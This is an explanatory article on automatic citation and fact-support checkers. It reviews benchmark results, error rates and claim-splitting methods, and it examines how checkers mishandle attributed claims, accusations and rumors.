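| Gemini Ultra with eight examples | 57% | 37% |

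The pairs in RefNLI were chosen based on another NLI model's predictions, so these percentages would be too pessimistic for ordinary search results. The set also has no low-overlap comparison group. Chen and colleagues instead blame the annotators of the training data, who assumed that both texts describe the same event. That assumption is often false for passages retrieved by a search engine.

### How often checkers are wrong

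Some benchmarks for support checkers report macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for supported and unsupported claims. On *AttributionBench* (2024), which combines several datasets of claims and cited evidence, a fine-tuned GPT-3.5 reached about 80%. Godbole and Jia note that many of the errors arose because the human annotators had information that the checkers lacked. *Automatic Evaluation of Attribution by Large Language Models* (2023) reports that GPT-4 was about 85% accurate on citations from Microsoft's New Bing, though GPT-4 also powered New Bing and so was grading its own answers.

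Wrong labels limit how precisely anyone can measure these error rates. Seo and colleagues took 1,749 examples from 14 benchmarks and had four language models judge them. Where at least one model disagreed with the label, other language models assessed its reasoning, and two people then reviewed the 344 cases in which that reasoning looked sound. They found 117 wrong labels (6.7% of all the examples), 159 ambiguous cases (9.1%) and 68 clear errors by the models.

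After Seo and colleagues corrected the wrong labels and removed the ambiguous examples, MiniCheck fell from second place to fifth, behind OpenAI's o1 and two open reasoning models that it had previously beaten. This ranking excluded the four models that had flagged the errors, but the procedure could still favor large language models in general, because the researchers never looked for wrong labels that all four models agreed with. On the corrected data, o1 did best of all when its prompt included nine solved examples.

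These results provide little evidence about attributed claims that repeat the source's wording, because Seo and colleagues had removed claims that closely matched a passage in the document as too easy to verify. An accusation copied from the document without "the auditor said" would match just as closely, so the filter would probably have removed it too.

In *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?*, Leung, Lumer and colleagues (2026) tested newer models, though not the strongest of late 2026. Eight language models judged 624 claims, each paired with a cited web page, all from one long report on 25 topics. The researchers had deliberately introduced errors, such as wrong dates, reversed causes or exaggerated numbers, into about 60% of the claims. Six language models proposed the correct labels, and a human reviewer checked them all and settled the disagreements.

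When the models judged whether a page supported a claim, their F1 for supported claims ranged from 0.649 for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.750 for Claude Opus 4.6. The confidence intervals all overlapped, so the test does not establish which model is best. Cost predicted quality poorly, even though the most expensive model cost 49 times as much as the cheapest.

The models rejected about 86% of the claims with the subtlest introduced errors and nearly all of those with the most obvious ones. But they also rejected 18% to 47% of the claims that the cited page supported. Leung and colleagues conclude that the main problem is that the models are too strict.

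That conclusion doesn't fit every model equally well. Only 115 of the pairs (18.4%) were supported. GPT-5.4-mini rejected 18.3% of these and had an F1 of 0.671, which implies that it accepted about 94 supported pairs and 71 unsupported ones. Roughly 43% of the pairs it accepted were therefore unsupported, even though it accepted only 14% of all unsupported pairs. The same calculation for GPT-OSS-120B gives about 61 supported pairs and 12 unsupported ones, so only about 16% of the pairs it accepted were unsupported, but it rejected nearly half of the supported pairs. The two models have similar F1 scores but would suit very different uses.

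None of the 19 kinds of error that Leung and colleagues introduced presents a reported claim as fact. One credits something to the wrong person or organization but does not remove the attribution. The high detection rates therefore may not apply to claims like the one about the bank.

### Support that entailment leaves out

A source can be good evidence for a claim without entailing it. Mor-Lan and Levi labeled pairs of sentences from news articles. Of the 293 pairs in which the first sentence made the second more likely, 245 (84%) were not entailments. In one of these, someone says that a nightclub can't operate with social distancing, and the second sentence reports that a nightclub operator plans to reopen without Covid measures. An ordinary NLI model classified all the pairs as supporting, undermining or neither with 72% accuracy, but always answering "neither" would have been about 70%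 accurate.

The 84% is not an estimate of how many good citations an entailment checker would reject, because Mor-Lan and Levi define support broadly. Few editors would accept the remark about social distancing as a source for one company's plans. The rejection rates of 18% to 47% in Leung and colleagues' test are more relevant to a user of such a checker, though they come from a single report.

Whether a source supports a statement can also depend on what the reader wants to know. In *Benchmarking Query-Conditioned Natural Language Inference*, Canby, Chen and colleagues (2025) compare "Jack is working in the park" with "Jack is sleeping in the park". The sentences agree about where Jack is but contradict each other about what he is doing. The researchers built a benchmark in which each pair of texts comes with a question, and none of the prompting methods they tried scored above 83% on any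 of its datasets.

Xu, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *CiteEval*, object more broadly to treating citation quality as a yes-or-no question about entailment. A checker that sees only the cited passages can't tell whether the system ignored a better one. In their example, an answer about inertia cites a science-fiction film script when a physics book was available, and the citation gets full marks because the script entails the statement. A citation that supports only part of a statement gets no credit, even if no retrieved passage supports more. ALCE also gives every uncited sentence a recall of 0, including sentences that need no citation, such as one that repeats the user's question.

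To test their alternative metric, Xu and colleagues had people rate the citations in 1,200 answers from 1 to 5, and compared the ratings with automatic scores on 1,000 of these answers. ALCE-style recall, with an NLI model as the checker, correlated at 0.41 with the ratings of individual statements and only 0.22 with those of whole answers. Xu and colleagues' metric, which gives GPT-4o the question, the full answer and every retrieved passage, reached 0.73 and 0.67. The stronger model cannot explain all of this improvement, because GPT-4o reached only 0.45, little better than the NLI model, with another method that judges only whether the cited source supports the statement.

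The comparison somewhat favors their metric because the instructions for the human raters covered redundancy, missing evidence and the credibility of sources, which the metric also considers. The NLI model's low correlation with these ratings shows that entailment is only part of citation quality, not that the model was bad at judging entailment.

Entailment also can't show whether a system used the source it cites. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, point out that a model may answer from memory and then look for a passage that agrees. They found that up to 57% of the citations in their experiment were like this. Such a citation works as well as any other for verifying the claim, but it misleads a reader who wants to know where the answer came from.

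### Whether a rough score can still rank systems

One reply to these objections is that a developer often needs only to know which of two systems is better. Human evaluation is expensive and hard to reproduce, as Gao and colleagues point out, while an NLI model applies the same test to every system at little cost. If the checker passes a share t of the supported claims and a smaller share f of the unsupported ones, a system whose claims are supported at rate s gets the score

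score = t · s + f · (1 − s)

This increases with s, so the ranking is right as long as t and f are the same for every system. The invented example doesn't meet that condition, because f is 0.80 for system A and 0.10 for system B.

The available evidence on real rankings is more reassuring than the example. Godbole and Jia compared pairs of systems on eight datasets and found no case where a checker scored one system significantly higher while human labels put the other significantly ahead. However, GPT-4-turbo misjudged 26% of the pairs and Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B 20%, either by missing a real difference or by finding one that the human labels did not show. On summaries of city council meetings, the human labels showed a significant difference in 5 of 15 pairs, of which GPT-4-turbo detected two and Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B none.

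These datasets are a weak test of whether full reversals happen. Each covers at most six systems, often with similar error rates, so most pairs had no significant difference to reverse. Godbole and Jia also did not select systems that differed in how much they copied, which is when a reversal is most likely.

The scores are much less reliable for estimating how often a system errs. People found at least one unsupported sentence in 49% of one system's summaries of media interviews. GPT-4-turbo flagged 19% of the summaries and MiniCheck-RoBERTa flagged 79%, although the two checkers had nearly the same balanced accuracy on that dataset.

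A developer who knows t and f can correct for them by solving the equation for s:

s = (score − f) / (t − f)

For system A in the invented example, this gives (0.905 − 0.80) / (0.95 − 0.80) = 0.70, the true value. But if the developer had measured f on system B, the result for A would be (0.905 − 0.10) / (0.95 − 0.10), or about 0.95. Godbole and Jia tried an equivalent correction, measuring the checker's error rates on one system and applying them to five others. The average error in the estimated rate of unsupported claims fell from 14.4 to 7.2 percentage points on answers to web search questions but rose from 3.9 to 15.3 points on news summaries. Adjusting the probability at which the checker accepts a claim worked better, reducing the average error on all four datasets. They advise anyone who says that one system makes fewer unsupported claims than another to review the checker's judgments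 by hand on claims from both systems.

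## Reported speech, beliefs and accusations in source checking

A source can assert a claim or attribute it to someone, and so can the sentence that cites the source. Whether the source supports the sentence depends on how each one presents the claim.

| | The source asserts: "The bank misled the regulator." | The source attributes: "The auditor said the bank misled the regulator." |
|---|---|---|
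| The checked sentence asserts: "The bank misled the regulator." | Supported | Not supported (dropped attribution) |
| The checked sentence attributes: "The auditor said the bank misled the regulator." | Not supported (added attribution) | Supported |

A sentence that drops an attribution still repeats the source's words, so a checker that relies on shared words will tend to pass it. Adding an attribution gets less attention but can do as much harm, because it credits someone with a statement they may not have made. If a newspaper states on its own authority that the bank misled the regulator, it doesn't follow that the auditor said so. Shared words are less of a danger here, since "auditor" and "said" don't occur in the source. But a checker that treats attributions as unimportant will still accept the added one, as MNLI's annotators did with a hypothesis that added "said the report".

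When both texts attribute the claim, the attributions must also match. "The auditor suspected" does not support "the auditor said", and neither supports a sentence that credits the regulator. Some verbs, such as "revealed", also present the claim as true. A sentence that changes "said" to "revealed" therefore belongs in the table's top row, even though it still names the auditor.

### Accusing and criticizing

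Accusations follow the same logic, but the grammar hides it. Compare these two sentences:

- The auditor accused the bank of hiding losses.
- The auditor criticized the bank for hiding losses.

A sentence saying that someone criticized a bank for hiding losses takes it for granted that the bank hid them, but a sentence saying that someone accused the bank of hiding losses does not. The linguist Charles Fillmore explained this difference around 1970 in his analysis of what he called verbs of judging. These verbs involve the ideas that someone is responsible for an act and that the act was bad. A person who accuses the bank says that it is responsible and takes the badness for granted, while a person who criticizes the bank takes its responsibility for granted and says that the act was bad.

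Negation makes the difference between "criticize for" and "accuse of" clearer. "The auditor did not criticize the bank for hiding losses" still suggests that the bank hid them, while "The auditor did not accuse the bank of hiding losses" does not indicate whether it did. In the notation for verb signatures, "criticize for" is +/+, like "know that", and "accuse of" is ◦/◦, like "say that".

The word "criticized" suggests, but does not guarantee, that the criticized act happened. A reporter may use it to relay only what the auditor assumed, and "The auditor criticized the bank for hiding losses that turned out not to exist" is odd but understandable. "Supported" is still the right verdict when the source says "criticized", though a plain statement would be stronger support.

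Changing "accused of" to "criticized for" in a summary is therefore a serious error, because it presents the hiding of losses as a fact. The error is easy to miss because the summary still names the auditor and keeps the words "hiding losses". A checker should treat it as a dropped attribution.

Legal language can mislead in similar ways. "Prosecutors charged the bank with fraud" reports what prosecutors did but doesn't establish that the bank committed fraud. In "the bank's alleged fraud", "alleged" has the same effect as "allegedly", a word ChatGPT mostly ignored in 2023. Deleting "alleged" leaves "the bank's fraud", which is still grammatical but asserts that the bank committed the crime.

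Neither HANS nor Ross and Pavlick's verb list includes "accuse of"; the list covers only verbs followed by "that" or "to". Their results may not carry over to accusations, because an accusation shares fewer words with the claim. "The auditor said the bank hid losses" contains "The bank hid losses" word for word, but "The auditor accused the bank of hiding losses" lacks the word "hid", so the lexical overlap heuristic does not predict entailment.

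A model might still accept such a pair, since BERT accepted most attributed claims in the experiments by Yanaka and colleagues, where the wording often changed. A good test would compare a premise that uses "accused of" with one that uses "criticized for". Both premises share the same words with "The bank hid losses", so only the verb and its preposition could explain a difference in the model's answers.

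### Attribution lost in claim splitting

Many checkers split a text into small claims, look for evidence on each one, and then combine the verdicts. A careless split turns "The auditor said the bank misled the regulator" into "The bank misled the regulator". The checker then looks for evidence that the bank misled the regulator, although the writer claimed only that the auditor said so.

As a result, even a perfect checker would misjudge the original sentence. If the source attributes the claim to the auditor, the original sentence is supported, but the checker correctly rejects the bare claim and raises a false alarm. If the source asserts the claim and the writer invented the auditor's statement, the checker correctly accepts the bare claim and misses the invention. A checker that treats attributed claims as fact would avoid the false alarm because its error would cancel the splitter's,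 so correcting the checker alone could make the whole system look worse.

In *Decomposition Dilemmas*, Hu, Long and Wang (2024) examined cases that a checker got right on the whole text but wrong after the text was split. They describe four kinds of error: omitted context, ambiguity, excessive splitting and altered meaning. They do not list lost attribution separately, but it would fit under omitted context or altered meaning.

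The errors introduced by splitting claims can outweigh the benefits. On claims from Wikipedia, a MiniCheck model had a balanced accuracy of 80.0% without splitting and 71.1% to 76.8% with three splitting methods. AlignScore, a weaker checker, gained about two points from two of the three methods. Hu and colleagues also had a language model look for the four kinds of error and revise the split. For one method, this raised balanced accuracy on ChatGPT's answers from 57.9% to 67.0%. These figures don't measure how many of the errors were lost attributions.

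Claimify, a claim splitter from Microsoft Research, has an explicit rule against losing them. It uses a language model in three stages, which *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) describes as follows.

1. Selection drops sentences that contain nothing verifiable, such as advice or opinion.
2. Disambiguation rewrites unclear sentences, or drops them if the context doesn't settle what they mean.
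3. Decomposition splits what remains into claims that a reader can understand on their own.

The instructions for the last stage require the model to preserve who said or did something. In one example, John highlights the importance of transparent communication and mentions Project Alpha, which aims to double customer satisfaction. Extracting "Transparent communication is important" would be wrong because it omits John. "Project Alpha aims to double customer satisfaction" is acceptable without his name because that statement is probably the writer's own.

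Another worked example in the same instructions does drop an attribution. The sentence begins "The senate points out that its bill", and the extracted claims state directly what the bill recommends. Dropping the attribution seems harmless here, because "points out" presents what follows as true and a senate knows what is in its own bill. But the instructions then give the model both a strict rule and an unexplained exception to it.

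It can also be unclear where an attribution ends. One test sentence begins "According to CNN", praises solar power as a response to the climate crisis, and adds that it could dominate the US grid within ten years. The prediction could be CNN's or the writer's. Claimify extracted nothing from this sentence, partly because of this ambiguity and partly because the text did not say when the ten years start. This avoids a false attribution but leaves the clear part of the sentence unchecked. Claimify discarded only around 1% of usable sentences because of ambiguities of any kind.

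A claim can keep its reporting verb and still be matched to the wrong source. Metropolitansky and Larson discuss the sentence "Miller has been described as the architect of Trump's controversial immigration policies". A splitter could shorten it to "Miller has been described as an architect", which keeps the reporting verb but drops the immigration policies. A web page about a building architect named Miller would then count as support.

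They compared Claimify with three other splitters on answers from Microsoft Copilot. A language model judged whether each extracted claim followed from the original sentence, its context and the user's question. Its instructions said that "John highlights that P" does not entail P, so it should have marked a lost attribution as an error. The last column is calculated from the other two.

| Splitter | Claims judged | Followed from the text | Did not follow (approximate) |
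|---|---|---|---|
| VeriScore | 7,420 | 99.2% | 60 |
| Claimify | 12,406 | 99.0% | 120 |
| SAFE | 22,786 | 96.6% | 770 |
| DnD | 27,717 | 89.1% | 3,020 |

If the judge was accurate, the last column is an upper limit on lost attributions of the kind its rule covers. The judge agreed with Metropolitansky and Larson's own labels on 75 of 80 claims. The true numbers of such losses are probably much lower, since the two most common errors they noticed were outside knowledge and invalid inferences. The judge was instructed to ignore phrases such as "According to" followed by a citation, so the table does not count their loss.

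The only lost attribution they describe comes from their evaluation, not from Claimify. They had a language model list the pieces of information in each sentence to measure how much of a text the splitters covered. It listed the constant speed of light as a plain fact from "Einstein's recognition that light always travels at a constant speed". They count this as an error because it turns one person's viewpoint into a general statement. But "recognition" is veridical, like "realized", so the plain fact does follow. A rule that treats every mention of a speaker or thinker alike can therefore be too strict.

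A newer splitter also tries to preserve attributions. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues, 2026) has a model with 8 billion parameters list the relations that give a sentence its meaning, including attribution, cause, time and negation, before splitting the sentence. Training the model improved the checker's macro-F1 by 2.6 points compared with using an untrained model given the same instructions, but this gain is for all kinds of sentence, not just those with attributions.

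Part of the training could work against keeping attributions. One reward depends only on whether the final verdict matches the correct label, so a split that drops "the auditor said" still gets the full reward if the verdict happens to be right. A second reward, for claims that keep all their necessary qualifiers, should counteract this.

### Rumors that count as evidence

A checker can also drop an attribution when reading the evidence. Suppose a post claims that a bank is about to fail, and three newspapers report that a rumor of its failure is spreading. The newspapers have confirmed only that the rumor exists, but a careless checker will count them as three sources supporting the claim. This is the dropped attribution in the table, where the post asserts something that the sources only report others as saying.

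Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *CoVer*, built a system with a safeguard against this error. It decides whether a claim is supported or refuted when the evidence conflicts. A language model, GPT-4o, first labels each piece of evidence as supporting, refuting or irrelevant. It also rates the evidence from 0 to 1 on four qualities, whose average is the item's weight:

weight = (directness + factual match + reliability + informativeness) / 4

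Text that only reports that a claim exists should get a low score for informativeness, but that may not be enough. A respected newspaper's report of a rumor could score 0 on informativeness and 1 on the other three qualities, for a weight of 0.75. Three such reports would add up to 2.25 and outweigh two direct refutations with a weight of 1 each.

The side with the greater total wins, and the model then checks whether the better evidence on that side entails the claim. If the result is "supported", a second check rejects evidence that only quotes a claim or rumor, repeats a headline, concerns a different person or time, or is only related to the topic. If the evidence fails, the verdict changes to "refuted".

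Zhang and colleagues ran the system with and without this second check on seven test sets. The table shows four of them. Two come from ContraNote, their collection of posts on X with conflicting notes from other users.

| Test set | Accuracy with the check | Accuracy without it | Supported items recognized with the check | Supported items recognized without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ContraNote: which note deserves priority | 88.5% | 68.5% | 100.0% | 64.9% |
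| FEVER: claims about Wikipedia topics | 93.4% | 88.5% | 91.6% | 86.5% |
| ConflictBank: simulated conflicts | 73.5% | 70.0% | 36.2% | 34.5% |
| ContraNote: whether the post is supported | 86.0% | 85.5% | 31.4% | 28.6% |

The check as described can't fully explain the 20-point gain in the first row. The check can only change "supported" to "refuted", so removing it should never reduce the number of supported items that the system recognizes. Yet that number fell on six of the seven test sets and stayed the same on the other. Something else must have differed between the two versions, or varied from run to run. The largest gain also comes from choosing between notes, which is a fairly different task from source checking. The gain in judging whether a post is supported was half a point.

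The comparison also doesn't separate quoted rumors from the other weak evidence that the check rejects. Because the system has no neutral label, it labels a claim "refuted" when the only support is a rumor. "Not supported" would be more accurate, since a rumor may turn out to be true.

### Auditing sentences that name a speaker

Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, tested a safeguard for the bottom row of the table, where the checked sentence itself attributes a claim. Their system searches the sentence for expressions such as "said", "announced" and "according to". If it finds one and the first verdict is "supported" or "refuted", the model then checks whether the evidence establishes who made the statement, what they said and when. If not, the system changes the verdict to "not enough information".

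The audit is meant to catch added attributions and pass those that match the source, but in practice it made the results worse. With a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model and 293 claims, it ran 15 times and withdrew ten verdicts. Seven of the ten had been right, one had been wrong and was corrected by the change, and two were wrong both before and after. Overall, the audit lost six correct verdicts, while the system's other rules together gained one.

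Two of the seven mistakes came from the list of trigger words. One claim was that the first coronavirus case in a Wisconsin county "had been declared" by a certain date, and another was that 35% of revenue "goes to states". The system treated "declared" and "states" as reporting verbs, though neither claim was about what someone said.

The audit also set too high a standard for refuting an attribution by requiring an explicit denial, which many false quotations never receive. Evidence that a quotation first appeared on a satirical website is good reason to conclude that the person never said it, but Pavlíček and colleagues found that the audit blocked refutations of this kind.

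Ten withdrawn verdicts from one small model are too few for a reliable estimate. If the audit were equally likely to help or harm, a split at least as uneven as seven to one would occur about 7% of the time. The researchers had also used these claims while developing the system. They conclude only that developers should measure the errors such checks introduce as well as those they prevent, not that the checks are useless.

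A more basic limit for source checking is that the audit can't run on a sentence that has lost its attribution, such as "The bank misled the regulator", because it no longer contains "said". To catch the missing attribution, a system would have to look for reporting words in the source, near the passage that matches the sentence. CoVer's second check comes closer to this because it examines the evidence.

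### When somebody's word is enough

The table's rule on dropped attributions is strict, and editors often relax it for good reasons. If a central bank says it has decided to raise its interest rate, a writer can cite the announcement and state the decision as fact, because the bank knows what it has decided and announcing a decision is often part of making it. However, the announcement would not support a claim that the new rate has taken effect.

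An expert's finding depends less on the expert's word than a prediction does. "The researchers found that the drug lowers blood pressure" refers to a study that others can examine, and "found" suggests that the writer accepts the result. If the same researchers say the drug will save thousands of lives, they are making a prediction, and a careful writer would attribute it to them.

How far a statement supports a claim depends on how likely the speaker would be to make it if it were false. In terms of odds:

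odds after the statement = odds before × P(speaker says it | true) / P(speaker says it | false)

The numbers in this table are invented.

| Statement | Probability before | Speaker says it if true | Speaker says it if false | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A company says its chairman has resigned. | 1% | 95% | 0.01% | 99% |
| An auditor says the bank misled the regulator. | 10% | 60% | 2% | 77% |
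| A rival says the bank misled the regulator. | 10% | 50% | 40% | 12% |

The company's statement makes the resignation almost certain, because companies hardly ever announce resignations that did not happen. The rival's accusation is weak evidence, since the rival might well make it whether or not it was true. The auditor's accusation is real evidence, but it still has a 23% chance of being wrong, which is far too high to print a serious accusation as fact.

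A checker rarely has such numbers. It would have to judge the speaker's knowledge and motives, often from a name and a job title, and language models have so far been poor at telling reliable sources from unreliable ones. CoVer's reliability score applies to the source of the evidence, not the person quoted in it.

Philosophers disagree about what to do without such knowledge. David Hume held that people should trust testimony only as far as experience supports it. Thomas Reid held that they may trust it unless they have reason to doubt it. Reid's rule suits a company's routine announcements, but Hume's is safer for accusations, because wrongly believing one can ruin someone's reputation.

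A checker that did not accept any attributed statement as support would avoid these judgments, but it would flag so many harmless cases that the few dangerous ones would be hard to find. Reporters witness few of the events they write about, so much of the news consists of what officials, companies and witnesses told them. The newspaper readers studied by de Marneffe and colleagues took most plain "X said" reports as establishing what had happened.

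A checker that discards attributed statements would discard corrections along with rumors. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a post claiming that a study links COVID-19 vaccines to excess deaths. The best evidence against the post's claim is what epidemiologists and the journal's publisher said about the study, and those statements are attributed too.

Writers could pass the check by adding "said" everywhere, but "The company said its chairman had resigned" can sound as if the writer doubts the resignation. If writers attribute every fact to a speaker, readers can no longer tell which facts are disputed.

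AI-written answers often add another layer of attribution by opening with "According to" and a citation. The judge in the Claimify study had to ignore such phrases, which makes sense when they work like footnotes. But the cited page may itself only quote the auditor, and a checker still has to detect that attribution.

A checker could avoid much of the dilemma by reporting more than "supported" or "not supported". For the bank, it could return "the source attributes this to the auditor". The writer could then restore the attribution, which would make the sentence fully supported, or look for a source that confirms the accusation. For the chairman's resignation, an editor could accept the company's word and leave the sentence alone.
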